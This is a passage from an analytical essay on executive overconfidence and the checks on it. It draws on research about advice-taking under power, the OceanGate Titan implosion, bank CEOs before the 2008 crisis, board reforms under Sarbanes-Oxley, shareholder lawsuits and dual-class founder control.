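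In another experiment, the advice came from real students and varied in quality. Again, participants who had recalled having power gave it less weight. Their final guesses of university tuition fees were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the others, though that gap could be due to chance. See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people about to start business school and asked each person's coworkers how open that person was to advice. Those with more power at work seemed slightly less open. Coworkers tended to think people who took advice were better leaders.

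Power can make people ignore even expert advice, according to *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012). In one experiment, participants who had recalled having power completely ignored experienced advisers on 75.5% of their judgements, compared with 9.4% for those who had recalled lacking power. In another, where the advisers had been among the best 5% of earlier participants, the two groups ignored them on 56.0% and 6.7% of judgements. The powerful participants felt more competitive when their adviser was an expert, as if accepting the advice meant losing to the adviser. They gave expert advice more weight when the researchers encouraged them to cooperate.

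These figures warrant caution because Harvard Business School concluded that one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, had intentionally committed research misconduct, and Harvard later revoked her tenure, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Unprecedented punishment for Harvard behavioral scientist accused of falsifying data* (2025). *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (Byrne, 2025) reports that she denies the misconduct. Harvard's case concerned other papers, but Many Co-Authors, a website that collects information about the data behind her work, lists her as having run all four of the experiments on power and advice. That information comes from her co-authors, and the website has not checked it.

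Tost and colleagues also found much larger effects than See and colleagues did. In one of their experiments, the average weight on advice was 0.14 for the powerful participants and 0.63 for the others. Other researchers therefore need to confirm the claim that power makes people ignore experts, while the smaller effect on advice in general is better supported.

Running a company is a much stronger experience of power than writing about power for a few minutes, so the effect on real leaders could be larger. It could also be smaller, because a chief executive has far more to lose from a bad estimate than a student guessing tuition fees. She may also receive worse advice than the participants did, because subordinates may flatter her instead of telling her what is wrong.

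### What it is worth to be able to stop

Leaders can prepare for bad news by investing in stages, so they can stop cheaply if early results are poor. Overprecision makes staging seem less worthwhile, even to a chief executive whose forecasts aren't too optimistic on average.

Suppose a factory costs $100 million and is equally likely to be worth $180 million or $40 million. The company can build it now or first spend $5 million on a trial that will show which value is right. An overprecise chief executive correctly expects the factory to be worth $110 million on average, but she thinks the two possible values are $125 million and $95 million.

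| | Average gain from building now | Average gain from running the trial first |
|---|---|---|
| In reality | $10m | $35m |
| What she expects | $10m | $7.5m |

She skips the trial and builds now. The trial costs $5 million, and she thinks it has an even chance of preventing a $5 million loss, which would make it worth only $2.5 million. In reality, it has an even chance of preventing a $60 million loss, so it is worth $30 million. She will probably dismiss a warning from her engineers too, because the worst outcome she can imagine is only slightly bad.

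A real option is an investment that lets a company expand later without obliging it to. Joon Mahn Lee, Jung Chul Park and a colleague at INSEAD studied real options in American listed companies between 1997 and 2013. According to INSEAD Knowledge, overconfident chief executives invested less in real options than others did and made fewer alliances relative to acquisitions. A company can usually leave an alliance that disappoints, but an acquisition is very hard to reverse. Both differences were larger when the market was more uncertain, which is when the freedom to stop is most valuable.

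The comparison of alliances with acquisitions doesn't prove that overprecision was the cause. Overconfident chief executives buy more companies anyway, perhaps because they overrate what they can do with them. The effect of uncertainty is better evidence, since a leader who underestimates uncertainty should differ most from others when uncertainty is high. But the researchers define overconfidence as overrating one's own abilities, so the study tests overprecision only indirectly.

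### From optimism to concealment

A chief executive who ignores bad news may later have to hide it. Company accounts depend on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and an optimistic executive can sincerely choose estimates that are too favourable. The problem appears later, because overstating this year's profit usually reduces next year's.

Suppose a chief executive forecasts profits of $100 million, $110 million and $120 million over three years, and the company earns $90 million, $95 million and $100 million. In the first year, she is sure that customers who are late to pay will do so, so the company reports $100 million, which is $10 million too much. In the second year, those customers don't pay. Subtracting that $10 million leaves $85 million to report, so she needs $25 million of favourable estimates to reach her forecast. In the third year, those estimates also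 prove wrong, and she needs $45 million. She may have believed the first year's estimate, but it is hard to see how she could believe the third year's.

*Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (2012), by Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman, examines 49 companies that the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued for misreporting. In about a quarter of the cases, the misstatements seemed intentional from the start. In the rest, the first misstatement reflected optimism that was not necessarily dishonest, but it left the executives under pressure to misreport knowingly later. Schrand and Zechman also found evidence in larger samples that overconfident executives were more likely to begin misreporting this way.

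Sincere error and self-interest need different remedies, and the first can lead to the second, so a board that correctly judged its chief executive to be honest may be wrong about her two years later. However, the 49 companies are only those the regulator caught. An optimist whose customers paid in the end would not be among them, so we can't tell from these cases how often optimism leads to fraud.

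In *CEO Overconfidence and Stock Price Crash Risk* (2016), Jeong-Bon Kim, Zheng Wang and Liandong Zhang studied American companies between 1993 and 2010 and found that shares in those with overconfident chief executives were more likely to crash, meaning that the price fell unusually far in a short time. They argue that an overconfident chief executive explains away early signs of failure and keeps bad projects going, so the losses build up until she can no longer deny them and the bad news comes out all at once.

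The risk was greater where the chief executive dominated the other top managers and smaller where the company's accounting was conservative, meaning it recorded losses promptly and waited for firmer evidence before recording gains. Both results fit the explanation. But measures of overconfidence based on stock options select companies whose shares have already risen a lot, and those shares may have further to fall whatever the chief executive believes.

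### OceanGate

OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, in a submersible called Titan with a carbon-fibre hull. Stockton Rush, the company's co-founder and chief executive, designed and piloted Titan. In June 2023 the submersible imploded during a dive, killing all five people on board, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025).

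Rush had received warnings for years. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, listed safety problems in an inspection report and objected that nobody had properly scanned the hull for flaws. OceanGate fired him and later sued him. That March, more than three dozen people in the submersible industry signed a letter to Rush. They urged OceanGate to have an independent body check Titan against recognized standards and warned that the company's approach could be catastrophic.

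OceanGate did not have Titan certified and argued publicly in 2019 that outside checks slowed innovation. Operators normally have submersibles independently reviewed, according to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*. Like the $5 million trial in the factory example, certification takes time and money, and a leader who is already sure the hull is sound will expect to learn nothing useful from it.

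Titan also carried sensors meant to detect damage to the hull. At the end of a dive in July 2022, people on board heard a loud bang, and the strain readings changed on later dives. OceanGate attributed this at the time to the hull shifting in its frame. According to PortNews, the company did not investigate signs of structural trouble from earlier dives.

By then Titan had carried passengers to the wreck in two successive summers. This was weak evidence of safety, though it may have seemed to prove the critics wrong. A vessel with a 5% chance of failing on each dive has a 54% chance of completing a dozen dives in a row. If each dive also weakens the hull, a good record is an even poorer guide to the next dive.

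Rush risked his own life on Titan, so he probably believed it was safe enough. This is stronger evidence of sincerity than keeping stock options, and it shows that even the largest possible personal stake doesn't always make a leader careful. He may still have judged the odds correctly and accepted a considerable danger, but his passengers could not make the same choice unless they knew what he knew. The Republic reports that financial pressure led OceanGate to store Titan outdoors over the Canadian winter before the last dive, and changes in temperature damaged the hull.

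Rush did act on some bad news. After a pilot found a crack in Titan's first hull in 2019, OceanGate replaced the hull, although it made the new one from carbon fibre too. He seems to have responded to damage he could see but not to arguments that the design was unsafe.

OceanGate is well documented because people died. Founders who ignored a safety warning and had no disaster are hard to find, so this one case can't show how often ignored warnings lead to disaster or whether overconfident founders have more disasters than others. The investigators also knew which warnings had turned out to be right, while Rush had to judge them before the outcome was known.

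The case shows how warnings can fail even when they are specific, early and from qualified people. The Coast Guard considered Rush a major reason for the disaster (Deliso, 2025). Investigators found that he had ignored safety warnings and skirted regulations (Michigan Public, 2025). They also found a workplace culture that suppressed safety concerns (PortNews), so Lochridge's dismissal probably taught the remaining staff what could happen if they objected.

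Lochridge complained to the federal agency that protects workers who report safety problems, but no one stopped the dives. The industry experts could only write to Rush, and OceanGate's directors let him continue. A certifier could have refused to approve the hull, and Rush could not have fired it as he fired Lochridge, but he was free to dive without its approval.

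## Bank executives and risk before the 2008 crisis

Banks allow a better test of overconfident leadership than a single accident such as the loss of Titan. American banks went through two crises within ten years, in 1998 and from 2007, so researchers can compare what many chief executives did beforehand with what happened to their banks. Banks' worst losses are rare but very large, and much of the damage falls on people who had no say in the risks.

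Shareholders provide only a small part of a bank's money, so other people bear much of a large loss. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, funded by $6 billion from shareholders and $94 billion from depositors and lenders. It can make property loans with a 95% chance of earning an extra $1 billion and a 5% chance of losing $30 billion.

| | Shareholders | Depositors, lenders and taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
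| Property prices hold up (95%) | Gain $1bn | No change |
| Property prices crash (5%) | Lose $6bn | Lose $24bn |
| Average | Gain $0.65bn | Lose $1.2bn |

Overall, the loans lose $0.55 billion on average, but shareholders come out ahead. A chief executive who knows the odds and cares only about shareholders will approve the loans. An overconfident one who thinks the chance of a crash is 1% will also approve them, believing that the gains outweigh everyone's combined losses. Economists have argued since 2008 about which description better fits the people who ran the banks.

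### Lending in the good years

*CEO overconfidence and financial crisis* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2016) covers listed American banks from 1994 to 2009, with 1998 and 2007–2009 as crisis years. It classes a chief executive as overconfident if he or she had at least twice kept options that were more than 100% in the money. Lin (2016), one of the researchers, gives the main averages in a summary with the same title.

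| | Overconfident chief executive | Other chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in all loans, outside crises | 15.0% | 10.4% |
| Yearly growth in property loans, outside crises | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Chief executive replaced in crisis years | 25.9% | 15.8% |
| Bank failed in crisis years | 10.4% | 4.2% |

At these rates, $10 billion of property loans would grow in five years to about $23 billion under an overconfident chief executive and $14 billion under one who was not overconfident. Banks with overconfident chief executives also increased their borrowing faster relative to the value of their shares. In the crises, many of their loans from the good years went bad. Some depositors withdrew their money and the banks sold assets cheaply, which added to the losses.

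The failure rates probably rest on few cases, since 14 failures out of 135 and 5 out of 120 would produce exactly these percentages. The option measure is also more likely to classify chief executives as overconfident if their banks' share prices have risen. Fast lending can raise a bank's share price during a boom, so some of the link between lending and the measure may exist because lending affects the measure.

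Yueran Ma (2014) found a similar pattern when she measured chief executives' optimism by the growth in their holdings in their own banks. According to Silipo, Verga and Hlebik's *Confidence and Overconfidence in Banking* (2017), she found that property lending at banks run by the most optimistic fifth of chief executives grew by 20 percentage points more between 2002 and 2005, and that these banks' shares returned 15 points less during the crisis. Ma warns that chief executives who aren't free to sell the shares they receive as pay can look optimistic on this measure without being so.

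Silipo and colleagues doubt that overconfident chief executives caused the crisis. They studied American banks between 2000 and 2013 and judged each bank's confidence by how little it had set aside for bad loans, which let them include unlisted banks. Before 2007, moderately confident banks increased their lending, borrowing and risk more than the most confident banks did, and they lost more in the crash. The researchers think the most confident bankers react little to news, while less certain ones expand when the news is good.

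A bank may also set little aside for loan losses because its loans are safe. Some careful banks would then look overconfident, which could explain why the "most confident" group lost less. Even if Silipo and colleagues are right, their explanation still depends on optimism, since they blame a rise in confidence across most banks during the boom.

The losses of 1998 do not seem to have made banks choose more cautious leaders. Lin reports that banks with overconfident chief executives in 1997 were still likely to have one before the 2007 crisis. He takes this as a sign that some banks have an aggressive culture and appoint people who suit it. According to *Bank systemic risk and CEO overconfidence*, which covers American banks between 1995 and 2014, banks with overconfident chief executives also contributed more to the risk of the whole banking system, most of all in 2008 and 2009.

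### Bad incentives or bad beliefs

The economist Alan Blinder called poor incentives one of the most fundamental causes of the crisis. In his view, top bankers were making bets that would make them fabulously rich if they won and still leave them rich if they lost. American politicians took this argument seriously, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave shareholders a vote on executives' pay.

If a lack of personal risk caused the losses, banks whose chief executives had more of their own money at stake should have done better. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) tested this on 95 large American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive had shares and options in the bank worth $35.6 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz calculated how many dollars each chief executive would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1%, then compared this with the shares'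 return between July 2007 and December 2008.

Banks did worse when their chief executives had more to gain from a rise in the share price. A chief executive one standard deviation higher on this measure gained nearly five times as much from a 1% rise, and the bank's shares returned 9.6 percentage points less. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found the same result after allowing for the bank's size and capital and leaving out investment banks. The percentage of the bank that a chief executive owned was not clearly related to its share returns, so large stakes may not have made things worse, but they don't appear to have helped. Cash bonuses and options did not predict worse results either, once Fahlenbrach and Stulz allowed for other differences between the banks.

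The chief executives also lost an average of $31.5 million on their own shares, although the median loss was only about $5 million. James Cayne of Bear Stearns started with a stake worth $1,062 million and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers with one worth $912 million, and both banks collapsed in 2008. More than three quarters of the chief executives reported no sales of the shares they had held at the end of 2006, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any had hedged against a fall in the share price. Company rules don't explain why they kept so much, since such rules typically require a chief executive to hold shares worth three to five times their salary, and the median bank chief executive held more than 25 times theirs.

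This is good evidence that the chief executives did not expect the crash, but weaker evidence that they were overconfident. In the property loan example, a chief executive who correctly put the chance of a crash at 5% might also keep her shares, because the loans raise their value on average. If the crash came, she would lose as much as an overconfident chief executive. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude only that the risks seem to have looked profitable for shareholders beforehand.

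*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, 2014) tested whether bankers foresaw the crash by tracing their own home purchases. It covered managers who worked in securitisation, the business of bundling mortgages and other loans and selling investors a claim on the repayments. Managers who knew that house prices were about to crash would have sold their homes or put off buying, but many bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones near the peak. Bonuses would not have made them overpay for their own homes, so they probably believed that prices would hold up.

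The purchases suggest optimism about the housing market, which millions of other buyers shared, but not necessarily overconfidence. Most of the managers were also well below the top of their banks, and their bosses may not have shared that optimism.

In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann responded to the claim that executives had lost fortunes. They calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both sums were more than the executives' shares had been worth at the start. An executive who began with shares worth $100 million, collected $150 million from bonuses and sales during the boom, and then saw her remaining shares become worthless would still be $50 million better off than when she began, even if her wealth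 had fallen by several hundred million dollars from its peak.

So the executives had more reason to gamble than their final losses suggest, but they may not have known they were gambling. An executive who foresaw the crash would have sold the rest of her shares too.

Some bank executives may have had doubts. Peydró, Akin and Marin, in *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, found that share sales by a bank's top five executives before house prices peaked in mid-2006 helped predict how badly its shares did in the crisis. This does not contradict Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who looked at sales in 2007 and 2008. But executives at the banks that grew fastest may have sold more because the share price was high and they wanted to diversify their savings, so the sales before mid-2006 are only a hint of foresight.

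Incentives and beliefs could also have worked together. Luo and Song (2012), in *CEO Option Compensation, Risk-taking and the Financial Crisis*, link option pay to higher risk but not to better performance at banks between 1993 and 2011. Silipo and Verga, in *Banking Behavior*, find that both confidence and stronger incentives increased risk-taking, and that confidence mattered more before the crisis. Their result depends on how well they measured confidence and incentives, which is difficult to check.

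Whichever mattered more, a large personal stake did not reliably make a bank's leader careful. It does little to correct a sincere mistake, and it exposes her only to the shareholders' part of the loss. In the property loan example, shareholders bear $6 billion of the $30 billion loss, however many shares she owns.

### Boards that served their shareholders

Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz compared large banks in many countries and found that those with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis, even though strong shareholders can replace a reckless chief executive. Banks whose shares had risen most in 2006 also did worse. Investors seem to have rewarded banks for taking the risks that later hurt them, so boards that listened to investors had little reason to object.

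Such a board could have been doing its job properly. Suppose a saver spreads $1 million equally over 100 companies, one of which is the bank in the example. If the bank fails, she loses $10,000, or 1% of her savings. She pays none of the other $24 billion except as a taxpayer, so a board that acts faithfully for her will approve the property loans. If the government insures depositors' money, they have little reason to object either. Some economists cited by Fahlenbrach and Stulz argue that this insurance encouraged banks to take risks because its price did not reflect how risky each bank was.

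Luo and Song also find that large institutional investors favoured the option pay associated with greater risk, and attribute this to the investors' desire for quick rises in the share price. Giving diversified shareholders power therefore did not guarantee prudence, because limited liability protected them from most of the damage.

Beltratti and Stulz's result doesn't show that directors knowingly accepted the risks, since the directors may have been as hopeful as everyone else. It also doesn't show that banks would have been safer with one person in control. A controlling owner with most of her fortune in the bank would have more to lose than a diversified shareholder, but her losses would still be limited to the value of her shares.

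### Risk officers and regulators

Banks can also give someone other than the chief executive the job of watching for risks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as whether a bank had a chief risk officer and how senior that officer was. Banks with stronger risk management before the crisis had lower tail risk during it. Cautious banks are more likely to hire powerful risk officers and would probably have done better even without them, so the officers may not explain all of the difference.

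The rules that followed the crisis provide better evidence of cause and effect because the government imposed them on only some institutions. Kassner (2023), in *Taming Overconfident CEOs Through Stricter Financial Regulation*, followed 238 listed American financial institutions between 1999 and 2019. Before the crisis, institutions with overconfident chief executives were more than 15% riskier, as measured by movements in their shares. The extra risk disappeared while the rules were strict and returned after Congress relaxed them in 2018. It fell significantly only at the larger banks and other institutions subject to the stricter rules, which included requirements for risk committees and chief risk officers.

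Institutions under the stricter rules had not, on average, done worse in the crisis than the rest, so Kassner thinks it unlikely that they became more careful simply because they had suffered more. The extra risk returned after 2018, which also suggests that the rules had constrained overconfident chief executives without changing their minds.

Kassner cannot tell which of the rules worked, because they were introduced together with stress tests and closer supervision. He cites research by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, which found that requiring banks to have risk committees and chief risk officers had no significant effect on risk. The two results may be compatible, because a risk officer could restrain an overconfident chief executive but make little difference to one who already judges risks well, so the average effect across all banks would be small. That explanation needs testing,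 because a bank can also comply by appointing a risk officer whom nobody listens to.

Stricter rules may not have fully solved the problem. *Déjà Vu*, a study of mortgage lending after the crisis, found that banks with overconfident chief executives were still more likely to approve loans to risky borrowers, though the difference was smaller than before. The difference was larger at banks with powerful chief executives and weak governance, where a risk officer's objections probably had the least effect.

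## What boards, courts and shareholders can restrain

Outside banking, governments rarely tell a company how much risk it may take. Directors can refuse an overconfident chief executive's plan or dismiss her. Shareholders can elect new directors, sue the company or sell their shares to someone who will replace the chief executive. Researchers have measured how well several of these checks work, mostly at large American companies where no single person controls the votes.

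### A law that changed many boards at once

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 and the accompanying stock exchange rules changed many boards at once, for reasons unrelated to any particular chief executive. They required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and an audit committee of only independent directors to oversee the accounts. Chief executives also had to sign off the accounts personally.

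*Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2015) used these changes to test whether stronger boards improve overconfident executives' decisions. The 2014 draft, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, drew on about 22,000 yearly observations of American companies and measured confidence by how far in the money an executive's vested options were.

The law arrived soon after the dot-com crash, when many companies were cutting back, so a before-and-after comparison alone would mislead. The researchers therefore compared the change in investment under confident chief executives with the change under others. Suppose confident chief executives invest 8% of their companies' assets before the law and 5.5% afterwards, while the others go from 6% to 5%. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.5, and that 1.5-point reduction is the estimated effect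 of the law.

After the law, the extra investment associated with a given level of a chief executive's confidence fell by about three quarters, or by a little under two thirds within the same company. The extra risk, measured by share price movements, also fell. Before the law, an extra dollar of research or capital spending added less to a company's market value under a more confident chief executive. Afterwards there was no significant difference, so the law seems to have cut mainly wasteful spending.

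The result for acquisitions is less clear. Investors' reactions to bids by overconfident executives did not change significantly. The bidders' shares did better in the months after a deal than they had after earlier deals, but other events in those months could also have affected them.

Almost nothing changed significantly at companies that had met the law's main standards in every year from 1998 to 2001, which suggests that the law caused the changes elsewhere. However, one measure of risk fell at these companies too. Only about 7,500 observations included the necessary board data, and real effects are harder to detect in a smaller sample.

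Some of the improvement in profits may be cosmetic. Wisconsin School of Business' *Can Reaching Corporate Income Goals Result in CEO Overconfidence?* (2015) describes research by Hsieh, Bedard and Johnstone, who found that after the law, overconfident chief executives were more likely than others to use accounting estimates to raise reported profits. They also raised profits by holding down expenses such as research and advertising. The desire to report higher profits can't easily explain the fall in capital spending, because companies spread the cost of a new factory over many years and cancelling one hardly raises the current year's profit.

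The law changed several things at once, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from independent directors. The study also warns that heavier constraints could do harm by restricting overconfident chief executives too much.

### Boards that block the wrong deals

A board that opposed every acquisition would restrain overconfident chief executives, but it would also stop good deals. Kolasinski and Li (2011), in *Can strong boards and trading experience help CEOs make better decisions?*, tested whether boards can tell overconfidence from justified confidence. If a chief executive bought her own company's shares and they then did worse than shares in companies of similar size, Kolasinski and Li classed her as overconfident in the period just before the purchase. If the shares did better, they classed her as justifiably confident.

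Kolasinski and Li prefer this measure to the option measure partly because an executive might keep her options through procrastination, whereas buying shares takes a deliberate decision. A purchase can still lose money through bad luck. They argue that such luck would make a link between overconfidence and acquisitions harder to find, since it should be unrelated to whether the company is about to buy another.

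Both groups made more acquisitions than other chief executives. Only the overconfident group made more acquisitions outside their own industry, and only their bids drew a significantly worse reaction from investors than the average bid.

Kolasinski and Li defined a strong board as one with four to twelve directors, most of them independent. Strong boards reduced the number of acquisitions by overconfident chief executives but not by justifiably confident ones, so they do not seem to have opposed acquisitions in general. Directors may be able to tell from meetings and documents whether a chief executive has good reasons for a deal. In the version published in 2013, Kolasinski and Li also conclude that strong boards help overconfident chief executives avoid honest mistakes.

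Kolasinski and Li also found that once-overconfident chief executives made better acquisitions after losing money on their own share purchases. Chen and colleagues found that overconfident executives learned much less from forecasting errors. Kolasinski and Li think a personal loss works because its consequences are direct, prompt and hard to explain away. But a chief executive whose shares have done badly may also have a more watchful board and less money to spend, which could explain part of the improvement.

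Many founders won't learn this lesson, because a founder who already owns a large stake has little reason to buy more shares. Share prices move for many reasons, so she can more easily blame the market for a fall in the value of that stake than for a loss on shares she chose to buy.

### Power without expertise

Independent directors may still know too little to judge a technical plan. Kraft and colleagues studied 331 American high-tech companies from 1995 to 2006 and counted a patent as a breakthrough if it was among the 1% most cited for its year and technology. A board scored highly for expertise if its directors had served at companies in several industries while those companies were producing breakthroughs. It scored highly for power if most directors were outsiders, the chief executive did not chair it, and the directors had long service and large shareholdings compared with the chief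 executive's.

On average, overconfident chief executives did not produce a clearly different proportion of breakthroughs, but the results varied greatly with the board.

| Board of a company with an overconfident chief executive | Estimated breakthroughs per 100 patents |
|---|---|
| Expert and powerful | 8.3 |
| Expert, without regard to power | 6.0 |
| Powerful but not expert | 1.0 |

Kraft and colleagues describe the highest figure as a 128% increase over the average of 3.9 for all companies, but the extra 4.4 they report is a 113% increase.

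Powerful boards without expertise did worse than boards with neither power nor expertise, although the difference narrowly missed the usual 5% significance level. Kraft and colleagues suggest that powerful boards without expertise notice the risks and short-term costs of an unusual project but not its promise, and can stop it. Expertise made no clear difference at companies whose boards had less power than the median. In a Strategic Management Society article, Kraft explains that overconfident chief executives take little interest in information that contradicts them, so directors need power to get them to change course.

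The boards may not fully explain these differences, because promising companies may find it easier to attract experienced directors. The study also measured successful inventions, and a director who can pick a good research project may be no better than others at spotting a dangerous one.

### When shareholders sue

In a securities class action, people who bought a company's shares sue together, claiming that its executives misled them and that this cost them money. They have to show that the executives lied or were reckless, not just honestly mistaken. An overconfident chief executive can be reckless without meaning to deceive anyone. She may promise results she has no good evidence for, or hold back bad news because she expects to fix the problem first.

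Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018), in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, studied shareholder class actions against American companies between 1996 and 2012, identifying overconfidence mainly by the 67% rule. Shareholders sued about 4.5% of companies a year when the chief executive was not overconfident. Overconfidence added about 1.5 percentage points, an increase of a third. If the risk were the same and independent each year, the chance of at least one lawsuit in ten years would be 46% with an overconfident chief executive and 37% without one. Shareholders were about as likely to win against both groups, so overconfident executives do not seem to have attracted more baseless claims.

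Overconfidence among other senior executives increased the risk further. Finance chiefs are well placed to question an optimistic forecast, but Malmendier, Pezone and Zheng found that overconfident chief executives tend to hire overconfident finance chiefs.

Stronger boards seem to have helped here as well. Before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a chief executive's overconfidence added 2.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of a lawsuit at companies that did not already meet the law's main standards. Afterwards, it added only about 0.3 points. At companies that already met the standards, overconfidence had no significant effect before the law, and little changed afterwards.

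A first lawsuit also seems to make overconfident chief executives more careful. Among companies that shareholders had already sued, those with overconfident chief executives were not significantly more likely than the rest to be sued again. Chief executives also appeared less confident on the option measure after a first lawsuit. A fall in the share price would have the same effect on that measure whatever they believed, so Banerjee and colleagues separately examined companies whose shares had not fallen.

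Companies that were sued under one chief executive tended to choose a less overconfident successor. Part of this may come from how overconfidence was measured. A successor promoted from within may hold options she received before the lawsuit, when the share price was higher. Those options would now be worth little, which could make her appear less overconfident.

In the press release *Overconfident CEOs are more likely to get sued* (2018), Banerjee calls this process "a dynamic, self-correcting system", but that is too hopeful. The lawsuits punish misleading statements rather than bad plans, so a chief executive who openly describes a foolish project and loses the money has misled nobody. They also begin after shareholders have lost money, which is too late if the first mistake is very large.

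The correction also depends on whether anyone can remove the chief executive. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues reported in an earlier draft, *Why do executives commit 'fraud on the market'?* (2014), that overconfident chief executives were more likely to face lawsuits when their companies had strong takeover defences. Overconfident chief executives were also more likely than others to leave after a lawsuit, but mainly when they were not well protected. Overconfident chief executives promoted from within were no more likely to leave than other chief executives.

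### What voting control takes away

If an ordinary chief executive ignores her directors, they can dismiss her, shareholders can vote against the directors or her plans, and another company can buy a majority of the shares and replace her. A founder with a majority of the votes faces none of these threats.

A founder whose shares carry extra votes can block a takeover even if she owns a small part of the company. Suppose she holds 20% of the shares, with ten votes each, and all other shares have one vote each. She then has 71% of the votes. A bidder who bought every other share would own 80% of the company but have only 29% of the votes, so the founder could keep running it against the bidder's wishes.

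Almost all the evidence that boards can restrain overconfidence comes from companies where directors can dismiss the chief executive. In the Sarbanes–Oxley study, the median chief executive owned 0.3% of the company's shares, and three quarters owned 1.2% or less. Even if those shares had carried ten votes each, the median chief executive would have had only about 3% of the votes. When these executives listened to independent directors, they knew the directors could dismiss them.

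The reform may not reach controlling founders. Nasdaq does not require a "controlled company" to have a majority of independent directors, and Mukunda reports that SpaceX planned to use this exemption. SpaceX's investors would also give up the right to bring class actions, a check that does not depend on votes.

A controlling founder can still appoint able, independent directors, and some may want to. But Kraft and colleagues' study suggests that directors' expertise does little for an overconfident leader when the board is weak. Two of the four parts of the study's power score compare the directors' length of service and shareholdings with the chief executive's. A founder who has run the company from the start and owns a large stake would therefore usually face a board that scores low on both.

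*Watching the Wolves*, a study of powerful chief executives and the Sarbanes–Oxley reforms, cites research by Pan, Wang and Weisbach to suggest that as chief executives gain control of their boards, companies may invest in more projects but choose them less well. It attributes this to empire building, but overconfidence would produce the same pattern, so the finding is a reason to worry about such control whichever is the cause.

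Lenders can still restrain a chief executive by charging more or refusing to lend. GUBERNA, a Belgian organisation for company directors, describes credit ratings as a soft constraint on overconfident chief executives. It adds that these executives are most aggressive when the company is doing well, which is also when it needs lenders least. Regulators can act too, as they did with the banks after 2008.

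Investors can also refuse to buy the shares, but this check has become weaker. According to Mukunda, Nasdaq competed for the SpaceX listing by cutting the wait for very large new companies to join its index from about three months to 15 days. It also gave companies that sell few shares to the public more weight in the index than those shares would justify. Funds that track the index must then buy the shares, whatever their managers think of the founder's control. He adds that Texas changed its laws to attract companies away from Delaware. If states and exchanges compete for companies, founders can choose the rules that restrain them least.

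### Founder control as a company ages

Dual-class shares can keep a founder in control for decades, while the company, the technology and the founder all change. Supporters of the structure often have in mind a young company whose founder understands its technology better than anyone else. Mukunda writes that Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, has shown that any early advantage of the structure fades over time.

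One reason is that founders often sell shares as they grow older. The table shows the effect of these sales when founders' shares carry ten votes each.

| Founder's portion of the shares | Founder's portion of the votes | Founder's part of a $10 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 91% | $5.1bn |
| 25% | 77% | $2.5bn |
| 10% | 53% | $1bn |

The founder now bears four fifths less of any loss but still wins every shareholder vote. This makes selfish decisions, such as excessive pay, more tempting, but it does less to explain honest mistakes.

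Mukunda's explanation, that power makes people less willing to listen, would apply to sincere errors too. The experiments on power and advice support it for short periods. Shares fell when a young founder died suddenly and rose when an old one did, which also fits the idea that founders become less valuable as they age. But most companies grow more slowly as they age, whoever controls them, so the fair comparison is with equally old companies that have one vote per share.

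A company could limit the problem by making the founder's extra votes expire, perhaps ten years after it first sells shares to the public, unless the other shareholders vote to renew them. The founder would have time to pursue a slow project but would eventually have to persuade others that it was working.

### The case for a controlling founder

More companies now have founder control, even though most governance experts dislike it. Google listed with two classes of shares in 2004, and Meta, Snap, Roblox and Pinterest later adopted similar structures. Mukunda reports that almost half of the American technology companies that listed in 2025 had two classes of shares.

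The management scholar Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian defend dual-class shares in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (2026). They argue that critics have misread *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, the 1932 book by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means that began the modern debate. Berle and Means warned about separating ownership from control because ownership was spread among huge numbers of small shareholders. None of them had enough votes to restrain a hired manager, who could run the company for his own benefit while owning none of it. A controlling shareholder does have enough votes, so Sonnenfeld and Tian see dual-class shares as a possible remedy.

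They also accuse critics of applying checklists without considering how companies perform or how much an exceptional leader can achieve. Their examples are Michael Dell at Dell, Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway, and Sergey Brin and Larry Page at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

A shareholder with most of the votes can watch a hired chief executive closely and dismiss him, which thousands of small investors would struggle to do. When a founder is both controlling shareholder and chief executive, nobody is left to do this, and a large stake in the company is not always enough to restrain him, as Viacom's purchase of Paramount showed.

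The examples are also all successes. Mukunda's main counterexample, Meta's spending on virtual reality, has so far been a failure. Neither list shows how often founder control works, because both leave out most of the companies that adopted it.

Most founders know more about their technology than their outside directors do, an advantage of founder control that studies of boards can easily miss. A board with power but little expertise may stop a good project, so giving it more power could make the company worse if the founder's judgement is sound. The case for checks is strongest where the directors understand the work or can hire people who do.

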